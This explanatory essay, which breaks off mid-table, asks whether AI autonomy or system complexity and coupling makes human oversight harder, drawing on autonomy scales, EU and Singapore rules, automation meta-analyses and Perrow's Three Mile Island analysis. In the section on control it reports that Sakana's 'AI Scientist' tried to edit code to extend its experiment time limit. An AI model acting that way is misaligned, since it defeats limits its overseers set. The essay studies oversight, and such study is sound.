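# Autonomy level, system complexity and the difficulty of human oversight

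## What is being judged: oversight, autonomy, complexity and coupling

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise an AI system so that they can notice, understand and correct its failures in time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. This requirement does not establish how hard a given system will be to oversee. Rules and safety frameworks often judge that by the system's autonomy, prescribing more supervision the more it does on its own.

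A rival answer comes from the study of industrial accidents. Charles Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes a theory that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and attributes the trouble to how a system's parts affect one another. On this view, people can lose control of a system even when each part is simple and has little freedom, because nobody can follow the interactions in time. If autonomy is the problem, an organisation should keep approvals in place and restrict what the system may do unasked. But another approval step may achieve very little if the problem is interaction, which calls for fewer connections and more slack.

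### Oversight and its loss

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight drawn from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for action. It measures effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the number and severity of harms, so a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective. Badly designed oversight can be worse than useless because it can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

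Human control is lost when the people responsible for a system cannot notice, understand or stop what it does before it causes harm. Many writers use "loss of control" for something far more drastic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it treats ordinary unreliability as a separate subject. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) proposes three degrees because existing definitions disagree so much. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

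The more modest sense of loss of control is the useful one for someone judging a payroll system or a coding tool. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents inside AI companies, uses a definition close to it. It treats control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, an engineer who finds a fault a day after the system has wiped the only copy of the data has lost control, even if she fully understands what went wrong.

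### Four conditions of oversight

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer published in July by the research institute Data & Society, breaks effective oversight into four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Much of its evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks.

Knowledge means a realistic understanding of what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail. One of the laboratory's tasks was to label, frame by frame, whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. A supervisor who doesn't know that this kind of mistake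 happens could have the whole plot on screen and still miss it.

Observation requires people to see and interpret what the system does on the way to its result. In another task, an agent had to compare the speed of a group of flies with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the permitted error, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. The researchers had to go through its procedure to discover that it had used one fly as a stand-in for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Even a complete record does not guarantee observation. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, producing a log of 7,230 words.

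Control is the power to direct the system and set limits that hold, for instance by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions. The company Sakana AI saw control fail while testing its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. The testers had set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

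Intervention means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the system before errors build up. A pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it, and even someone who can tell may press it too late. Carlucci and colleagues examine public documents about AI developers' controls and question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, given how fast agents act.

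The first three conditions support the fourth, and strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. Yet Passi and Singh found that builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. One system can therefore be called harder to oversee than another if the same people, with the same time, meet fewer of the four conditions, or if meeting all four takes more people and more time.

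### Autonomy, complexity and coupling in ordinary words

An agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools to pursue a goal. It might search the web, run code and edit files before it reports back, whereas a plain chatbot using the same model just answers questions. An agent's autonomy level is a rating of how much it decides and does without a person's approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. Developers can make a very capable agent wait for permission before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on simple work. The paper's example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do almost nothing, but its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of sums with nobody watching.

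Feng and colleagues count other AI systems as possible "users", so an agent that stops to get another agent's consent would rate as less autonomous on their definition even if no human had reviewed anything. A definition that requires a person's approval avoids this problem. "Autonomous" has a second ambiguity that is harder to remove. Passi and Singh distinguish delegated action (performing a task) from delegated discretion (judging how to perform it). A script that pays invoices every night has a great deal of the first and none of the second. Whether it counts as "autonomous" depends on which one the rater has in mind, and the answer can change which side a case supports.

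Perrow uses "interactive complexity" to describe systems whose parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. The number of parts matters little. An assembly line may have hundreds of stations, but a breakdown in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. By contrast, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a problem can appear far from where it began.

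A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a fault in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Perrow distinguishes tight coupling from complexity. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, so when a component fails, people can see what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can delay or retract a bad decision. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, several small failures can interact unexpectedly and bring down the whole system. Perrow calls this a "normal accident" because it follows from the nature of the system, though it may be very rare.

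The AI counterpart of the chemical plant is the agent pipeline, a system in which several AI components pass work to one another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes pipelines of planners, executors and evaluators, and warns that the interaction among these roles can obscure critical information before any person sees an output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an office example in which one agent processes a new employee, a second sets up computer access and a third arranges pay. Components can also affect one another without exchanging a message, through a shared resource, which is a store, service or model that several of them depend on. If the first agent writes the wrong job title into the staff database, the other two may set up the wrong access and pay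 even though they are working correctly.

The three properties plausibly affect different conditions of oversight. Complexity limits knowledge and observation. Tight coupling shortens the time for intervention. Autonomy weakens control most directly, and it also reduces observation somewhat, because people look at the system less often when designers remove approval steps.

### Two predictions and four combinations

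Supporters of the autonomy view hold that oversight gets harder as autonomy increases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes people's shrinking ability to monitor, understand and correct agents as "a risk that scales with the degree of autonomy granted". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) lists loss of control outside human-set guardrails among the risks that grow as systems become more agentic.

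On the other side, Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesises that a group of AI systems can fail even if each one is perfectly aligned with its own instructions, when feedback and the pattern of connections dominate behaviour. The blog essay *The Risk Isn't Agency. It's Interaction* makes the same argument about components that behave predictably in isolation and pass every check. One reader replied with an example of three agents, for building, social media posts and email, that were each safe alone but began to conflict and needed an extra layer to coordinate them. These are all reasoned positions, and none of them measures how well people oversee one kind of system compared with the other.

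A measurement would need cases where the two views disagree. Rating systems as high or low on each variable gives four combinations. In the table, "complex" means both complex and tightly coupled, because Perrow expects the worst trouble in such systems.

| Combination | Example | If autonomy is the right variable | If complexity is the right variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy, simple | An assistant suggests one line of code and a programmer accepts or rejects it | Easy to oversee | Easy to oversee |
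| High autonomy, simple | A calculator agent runs all day unattended | Hard | Easy |
| Low autonomy, complex | A planner, a coder and a tester share one memory, and a person approves every action | Easy | Hard |
| High autonomy, complex | Staffing, computing and finance agents trigger one another's actions with no sign-off | Hard | Hard |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish between the two views. If autonomy is the right variable, overseers should miss more of the calculator agent's failures, or catch them later, than those of the closely supervised pipeline; the reverse should hold if complexity is the right variable. The first and last rows do not help, because both views predict an uneventful year with a code-completion tool and a disaster in a large network of unsupervised agents, though people often cite such a disaster as evidence for one view.

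In the pipeline row, someone approves every action, so the autonomy rating is low. But the approver sees only a request at the end of a chain, and cannot tell what the planner left out or which stale entry in the shared memory the coder relied on. Mitchell and colleagues also report "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. If a failure gets through, a defender of the autonomy view can reply that the approvals were a formality and the system was highly autonomous all along. This reply has some merit, but it makes the view impossible to refute, because any missed failure would then count as proof of high autonomy.

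The complexity view has the same weakness. Its central term refers to what operators can understand, and after an accident it is tempting to say that nobody could have understood the system. Perrow describes how safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas release, then came back afterwards and found "an accident waiting" to happen. Both sides can avoid this hindsight by rating a system from its design, before anyone knows how it fared.

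Autonomy and complexity have no common unit, so the choice of examples alone could determine whether an extremely autonomous simple system appears harder to oversee than a mildly complex supervised one. Even a clean result would show only which variable mattered more over the range tested. The other variable could still have an effect, and their effects may well add together.

### Why ordinary cases are hard to read

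In practice, autonomy and complexity tend to rise together. Reid and colleagues list examples of agents "in increasing order of complexity and autonomy", treating the two as a single scale, which is nearly accurate for most products. A developer who wants an agent to finish a longer task without help usually gives it more tools, a memory and perhaps other agents to call on, and each addition creates new ways for parts to affect one another. So if more autonomous products were found to cause more trouble, either autonomy or complexity could be the reason.

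Other variables, such as speed and permissions, may explain some cases better than autonomy or complexity does. Passi and Singh point out that agents act quickly and across many systems at once, so small mistakes spread. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice on permissions and on the setting in which an organisation deploys the system. An agent that is allowed to delete a database can do far more damage than one that can only read it, even if the two are equally easy to oversee.

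A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent. Before anyone attributes a failure to autonomy or complexity, it is therefore worth asking whether the same people would have caught it if the same system had run at a tenth of the speed, had read-only access, or had an error record bad enough to keep them alert.

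## Rating autonomy, and what the rating predicts

Engineers began rating automation long before AI agents existed, and several of the scales now used for agents descend from theirs. A rating helps in planning oversight only if two people who examine the same system rate it roughly the same, and if the rating helps predict how people will cope when the system goes wrong.

### From ten levels to four stages

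Sheridan and Verplank published the classic autonomy scale in 1978, in a technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Responsibility shifts from the person to the machine across its ten levels. At a low level, a computer offers its operator a selection of options. Higher up, it chooses an option itself and may carry it out unless the operator vetoes it. At the top, it handles the whole decision alone. Researchers still use the scale. For example, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five autonomy levels for AI in software development and matches them to ranges on the 1978 scale.

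A machine can help with some parts of a job but not others, and a single autonomy rating for the whole system doesn't show which. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump that delivers the drug. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a hospital could fully automate diagnosis and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

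Researchers combine stages and levels into the degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a stage or takes on a later one. They can use it to rank many pairs of systems, but not to say how far apart two systems are, and some pairs can't be ranked. For example, software that makes the whole diagnosis but does nothing further has a high level at an early stage, while software that leaves diagnosis to the doctor and only suggests treatments has a low level at a later stage. There is no agreed way to say which is more automated.

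The car industry uses a simpler scale, the levels of driving automation from the standards body SAE International, which run from 0 to 5. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that the levels depend on how restricted the driving environment is, which driving tasks the car performs and who takes over when the car cannot cope. A level 2 car supports both steering and acceleration. At level 3 the car drives itself but relies on a human as the fallback, at level 4 it provides its own fallback, and at level 5 it can drive in any environment. Level 3 is awkward for the human, who is not driving but must be ready to start.

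### Scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role. They illustrate all five with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and runs the searches, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide up the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant who can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may no longer be able to take over its work. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent comes back only when it is stuck or needs a password or a signature for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

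Each step up this scale removes some means of control or intervention, but it doesn't necessarily change what the user can see. A well-made log at level 5 could be clearer than anything a collaborator gets at level 2. The levels therefore track control and intervention fairly closely but indicate very little about the other two conditions of oversight, knowledge and observation.

The labels can also be confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, two of which use the word "consultant" for different roles. In one, the AI is the consultant at level 2 and plays a substantive part only when a human calls on it. In the other, by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant at level 3 and the agent leads. A memo describing a "consultant-level agent" could therefore refer to a system that waits for instructions or one that works for hours on its own plan.

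Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to establish an agent's level. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, the agent gets level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with a user who at first only approves or rejects, then gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. An independent body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and check again whenever its tools or surroundings change.

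This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much supervision it gets. A mediocre agent that a company leaves running unsupervised all night would fail the solo round and receive a low autonomy rating. That result is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' own view of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

Cihon and colleagues rate an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, the software that routes a model's inputs and outputs, without running the agent. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, and scored each as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Much of the scoring depends on settings that a rater can look up, such as AutoGen's parameter for human input. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, while one set to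 "never" continues without waiting for input.

Three researchers, trained as raters, scored the applications. Their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on how agents interact (0.67) and whether agents consult a human (0.65), but less on how well people can monitor the system (0.47) and much less on what actions it can take (0.30). Developers often add their own tools, which makes the range of actions hard to determine from the code.

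### One system, two ratings

Two of the ten applications, GPT-Academic and AutoTx, show how much the choice of scale matters. The table gives the scores Cihon and colleagues assigned to them.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | GPT-Academic | AutoTx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | Higher | Middle |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the local machine | Higher | Middle |
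| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of agent interactions | No limit on agent interactions | Higher | Middle |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | Lower | Higher |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | Middle | Middle |

GPT-Academic gets the highest score on three of Cihon and colleagues' five attributes. But it consults its user after every step, which makes the user an operator or a collaborator, so it belongs at about level 1 or 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. AutoTx never consults its user and would be near level 5. Cihon and colleagues do not add up their five scores, but the totals would put GPT-Academic slightly above AutoTx, the reverse of their order on Feng and colleagues' scale.

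The scales disagree because Feng and colleagues rate only the user's part, whereas Cihon and colleagues also count permissions, how agents interact and the quality of the record. The broader scale may suit a general risk assessment, but it is awkward for testing whether autonomy makes oversight hard. People cannot easily observe a system that keeps no logs, so a scale that counts missing logs as autonomy links autonomy to difficult oversight by definition. Unlimited interaction among agents is closer to what Perrow means by complexity. The human-in-the-loop score alone is a cleaner measure of autonomy for this purpose, and the raters agreed on it reasonably well.

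Even that score can be misleading. In AutoGen, a user may talk to one agent while that agent runs many others that never ask a human for anything. An agent that asks after every step may also continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues wonder whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They suspect the answer depends on which actions require approval, so a rater has to look at the actions as well as count the requests.

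### Who relies on autonomy ratings

Article 14(3) of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of a high-risk system. The article provides no scale for autonomy and no rule for weighing it against risk and context, so a company could defend almost any of the ratings above. It does not mention complexity, though a regulator could treat it as a risk or as part of the context. Paragraph 4 comes close to the four conditions of oversight, since it requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

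Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

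Singapore's guidance for organisations has a more detailed scheme for agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, issued by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026, lists autonomy among the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the scope of its actions and whether anyone can reverse them. It separates the range of actions an agent is permitted to take from its freedom to decide when and how to act, so permissions do not affect the autonomy rating. The rating depends partly on the agent's instructions. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure counts as less autonomous than one that uses its own judgment, which reflects the difference between delegating an action and delegating discretion.

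To rate human involvement, IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' scale and reduces it to four levels, in which the human operates, collaborates, approves or observes. The middle two are hard to tell apart. At the "collaborate" level, the human approves significant steps, such as a payment. At the "approve" level, the human approves critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A company could move its agent from one level to the other by changing that amount.

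The framework considers how agents interact as well as how autonomous they are. It warns that when one agent invents an inventory figure, others may order far too much or too little stock, and that agents pursuing a common production goal may create unexpected bottlenecks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the 20 May 2026 update, lists multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) among the subjects of the new practices and case studies. The update drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

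Security agencies have also started to pair the two ideas. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, another US agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting agents. CISA's announcement (2026) attributes new risks, such as unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability, to agents' "autonomy and interconnectedness".

Other schemes still rely more on autonomy to judge risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents into risk tiers, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at each higher one. AI developers' own safety frameworks have used a related test of whether a model can complete a worrying task, such as earning its own revenue, without help. Feng and colleagues object to a simple pass or fail because an agent that can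 earn the money once a person clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

### What happens when the automation fails

All these schemes are based on the assumption that more autonomous systems are harder for people to supervise. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested a version of this assumption for decades. They give people the same task with different amounts of automation, make the automation fail and see how well people cope. Because the task stays the same, these experiments can vary autonomy while holding much of the complexity fixed, which comparisons of ordinary products cannot do.

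In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare higher levels of automation to taller trees, which fall harder when felled. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes matters worse when it fails. Their evidence is a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, which pooled the results of 18 experiments in fields ranging from process control to aviation.

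The experiments measured such different things that the team could not average their raw results. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, ranked them again by outcome, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. The resulting correlation, Kendall's tau, is +1 if the outcome measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. The table shows the average correlations.

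| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is well established, but the costs are less certain. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse after more automation, three found practically no relationship and one found the opposite. For situation awareness, which means knowing what state the system is in and where it is heading, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The team also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Under the stricter two-tailed test, only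 the routine benefit would remain statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The meta-analysis also suggests that performance after a breakdown may start to suffer when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. Six of the experiments compared conditions on both sides of that line. Their average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people lose track of the situation when they leave the choice of action to a machine.

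The figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. Those two found correlations of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the same research group. The idea that keeping humans in charge of decisions helps them perform after a breakdown is plausible, and would be useful if it held. But it would not help anyone choose between Feng and colleagues' upper levels, because an agent at level 3, 4 or 5 already selects most of its own actions.

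The results count against the popular view that a medium level of automation is best. The team found no threshold below which automation brought only benefits, and each increase seemed to add some risk when people had to take over.

Also, when the automation in these experiments failed, it stopped completely and participants had to do the job by hand. Someone overseeing an AI agent is more likely to face a plausible wrong answer from an agent that is still running, like the fly-leg labels that were all one frame out. The meta-analysis counted cases where people followed bad advice without noticing as a loss of situation awareness, so its closest figure for this sort of oversight is −0.29, which comes from experiments with inconsistent results.

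### The dispute over nuclear operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any of this carries over to complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, with commercial pilots, but worsened it in another, with military personnel routing simulated drones. Of the four, only the one with air traffic controllers examined what happened after a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no difference to anything it measured.

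Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from nuclear control rooms. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalyses four simulator studies, mostly from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In the most important one, from 2002, crews of licensed operators worked through realistic scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews carried out test procedures either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. In the scenarios a valve failed to close, and the experimenters measured how the crews dealt with it.

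More automation did not slow the crews down, worsen their performance or change their workload, and their situation awareness improved greatly with it. However, when the operators rated their own experience, they reported more problems from being "out of the loop" at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight than the performance measures. In their follow-up journal article in 2019, they concluded that the lumberjack model has "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

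Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the model, because the automation never failed. The valve stuck, but the procedure system kept working. A working assistant should make a fault in the plant easier to manage, and a more capable assistant should make it easier still. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to switch the procedure system off without warning or make it recommend a wrong step.

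This objection seems right, and it limits how far the study applies to AI agents. Overseers worry mainly about mistakes in the agent's own work, which correspond to a faulty procedure system. The study is somewhat reassuring about a different case, in which something else goes wrong and a working agent helps people deal with it.

Wickens and colleagues also object that the study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real drop in performance. They add that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure even if one existed. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge this in their article, though their 2018 table had listed the experiment's null result under routine performance.

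The last complaint is that the test of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were, not what their current values were. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the test by saying that it worked well in another simulator experiment and that its scores varied with the scenario. That shows that it measures something relevant, but an operator with good general knowledge of the plant might do well on it while losing track of events.

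Two of the other studies each fill only part of the gap. An experiment at the French utility EDF found that automated procedures improved routine performance, and found no evidence that they worsened it when something failed. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated system.

A 2009 study more closely resembled the situation of someone overseeing an agent. The automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators supported it when systems failed. Experts searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of the process and narrowed them down to 17 probable cases. After analysing these, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. However, the study varied only staffing, displays and the difficulty of the scenarios.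 Every crew had highly automated equipment, so the study cannot show how the same crews would have performed with less automation.

No one has yet run an experiment in which professionals work in a full-scope simulator, the automation itself fails, and the researchers measure performance both before and after the failure. Until someone does, a high autonomy rating is a moderate reason to expect that inexperienced overseers will have trouble when they must suddenly take over a task. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether this also applies to trained crews in a complex plant.

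### Practitioners who gave up on levels

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had adopted explicit levels of automation, arranged as a rigid hierarchy, and later dropped them. The airlines concluded from experience that this approach "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle, flight management computer and other features separately and in many combinations, which do not fall into a single order. The airlines changed their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination suited the situation.

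Oil drillers had a similar experience. At an industry workshop in 2014, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger said a technical group had discussed two of the standard scales over five or six meetings, then asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also decided against using levels in its 2012 study of autonomy in military systems.

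Jamieson and Skraaning ran into the problem when they returned to a simulator study from 1998. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and for how long the plant's controllers, protections and automatic programs had been active. None of the many formulas they tried matched the experts, and almost any classification was possible depending on the formula. Cihon and colleagues' raters did better, but they were reading settings in computer code. In the nuclear study, the task was to judge how automated a stretch of real work was, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know about an agent in use.

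The human-factors researcher David Kaber has defended the use of levels, and Jamieson and Skraaning set out his case to answer it. Kaber accepts that individual experiments conflict and that the models are imprecise. He still considers the models handy and the best the field can offer designers, and he thinks designers should not have to give them up before a replacement exists. He proposes finer-grained levels backed by better data, and cites the SAE driving levels as proof that practitioners find such scales useful.

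Jamieson and Skraaning answer that 65 years of imprecise predictions are reason enough to consider dropping the idea, even if no one has a substitute. They also note that the SAE scale leaves out automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both take over part of the driving, so a scale can be popular because it omits awkward cases.

Kaber's argument is stronger for rule-making than for prediction. A regulator or purchasing department needs something it can check before a system goes into use, and it is easy to check whether an agent must ask before it acts. The level is therefore a reasonable item to include on a form, but being easy to check doesn't make it a predictor of how well the overseers will do.

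The dispute over data reflects a disagreement about complexity. Jamieson and Skraaning say they share Perrow's view that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, not just in degree, and that the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. If they are right, grading automation more finely will not make the ratings better predictors, because results from a simple laboratory task would still not carry over to a complex plant. An assessor would first have to determine whether a system is simple or complex.

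## Rating complexity and coupling

Perrow, a sociologist of organisations, set out a way to tell simple systems from complex ones in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He looked at how the parts of a plant fit together, whereas accident investigators usually looked for a broken part or an operator's mistake.

Perrow's theory assumes that everything in a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and surroundings. Engineers therefore add backups and alarms, which can handle most failures that occur one at a time. In a normal accident, several failures combine in a way that defeats these safeguards. Perrow distinguishes normal accidents from component failure accidents, which are preventable and far more common.

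### Four small failures at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island had two water circuits. In the first, water under high pressure carried heat away from the core. Steam generators passed that heat to the second circuit, where the steam drove a turbine. Early on 28 March 1979, four things went wrong in quick succession:

1. The pumps that fed the steam generators stopped while workers were trying to clear a blocked filter, and the turbine shut down.
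2. Emergency pumps started as they should, but no water got through, because somebody had left valves closed on both lines after maintenance. A tag hanging on the control panel covered one of the lights that would have revealed this, and the operators took eight minutes to find out.
3. With nothing to take the heat away, pressure rose in the first circuit. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, both as designed. Then the valve stuck open, and water that should have been cooling the core escaped through it.
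4. The indicator light for the relief valve went out, so the operators believed the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

According to Perrow, three of these failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The crew could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the leak was dangerous. Pumps automatically began injecting emergency water. The operators had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank attached to the first circuit. That level was rising because water was boiling in the circuit and pockets of steam were pushing water up into the tank, even as the core ran short of it. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely,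 because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency water.

The reading was correct, but it misled them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions another source of confusion from Perrow's book: two pressure gauges that contradicted each other. The designers had not imagined that steam pockets could produce misleading readings. They also had not expected the zirconium around the fuel to react with water, and the adviser to Pennsylvania's governor was assured that it would not. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived in the control room suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve closed. More than half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted without the newcomer.

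The operators lacked two of the four conditions of oversight, knowledge and observation. They had plenty of control, and they used it to override automatic equipment that was responding correctly. Requiring a second person's approval would probably not have helped, since that person would have had the same training and instruments.

A light connected to the valve itself might well have prevented the accident. But the theory predicts that such repairs address one combination of failures after it has occurred and do nothing about the others that nobody has thought of.

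### The signs, and a chart of industries

The encyclopedia article lists signs by which an assessor can place a system on each of the two scales. The table simplifies the wording.

| Scale | What to look at | Linear or loose | Complex or tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Layout | Parts stand apart | Parts stand close together |
| Complexity | Connections | Each serves one purpose | Several parts depend on the same one |
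| Complexity | Subsystems | Separate | Interconnected |
| Complexity | Substitutes | Easy to find | Limited |
| Complexity | Feedback loops | Few | Many |
| Complexity | Controls | Separate, with one purpose each | Many, and they affect one another |
| Complexity | Information | Direct | Indirect |
| Complexity | Understanding of the process | Extensive | Limited |
| Coupling | Delays | Possible | Impossible |
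| Coupling | Order of steps | Can change | Fixed |
| Coupling | Ways to reach the goal | Several | One |
| Coupling | Spare supplies, equipment and staff | Available | Scarce |
| Coupling | Buffers and backups | People can improvise them | Only those the designers provided |
| Coupling | Substitutes | People can improvise them | Only those the designers provided |

The water level in the pressuriser is an example of indirect information, because operators had to use it to infer the level in the core. Engineers would call the office agents' staff database a common-mode connection, because several parts of the system depend on it.

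The list has two weaknesses as a measuring tool. Scarce substitutes count towards both complexity and coupling, so the two scales are not fully independent. And the last two signs of complexity, indirect information and limited understanding, come close to describing poor oversight. If an assessor includes them, complex systems will be hard to oversee partly by definition. The same problem arises when an autonomy scale counts missing logs. Using only the other six signs gives a fairer test of whether complexity makes oversight harder.

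Perrow also drew a chart with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other, and placed a range of industries on it. These are some of them, sorted as Williams and Yampolskiy sort them:

| | Linear | Complex |
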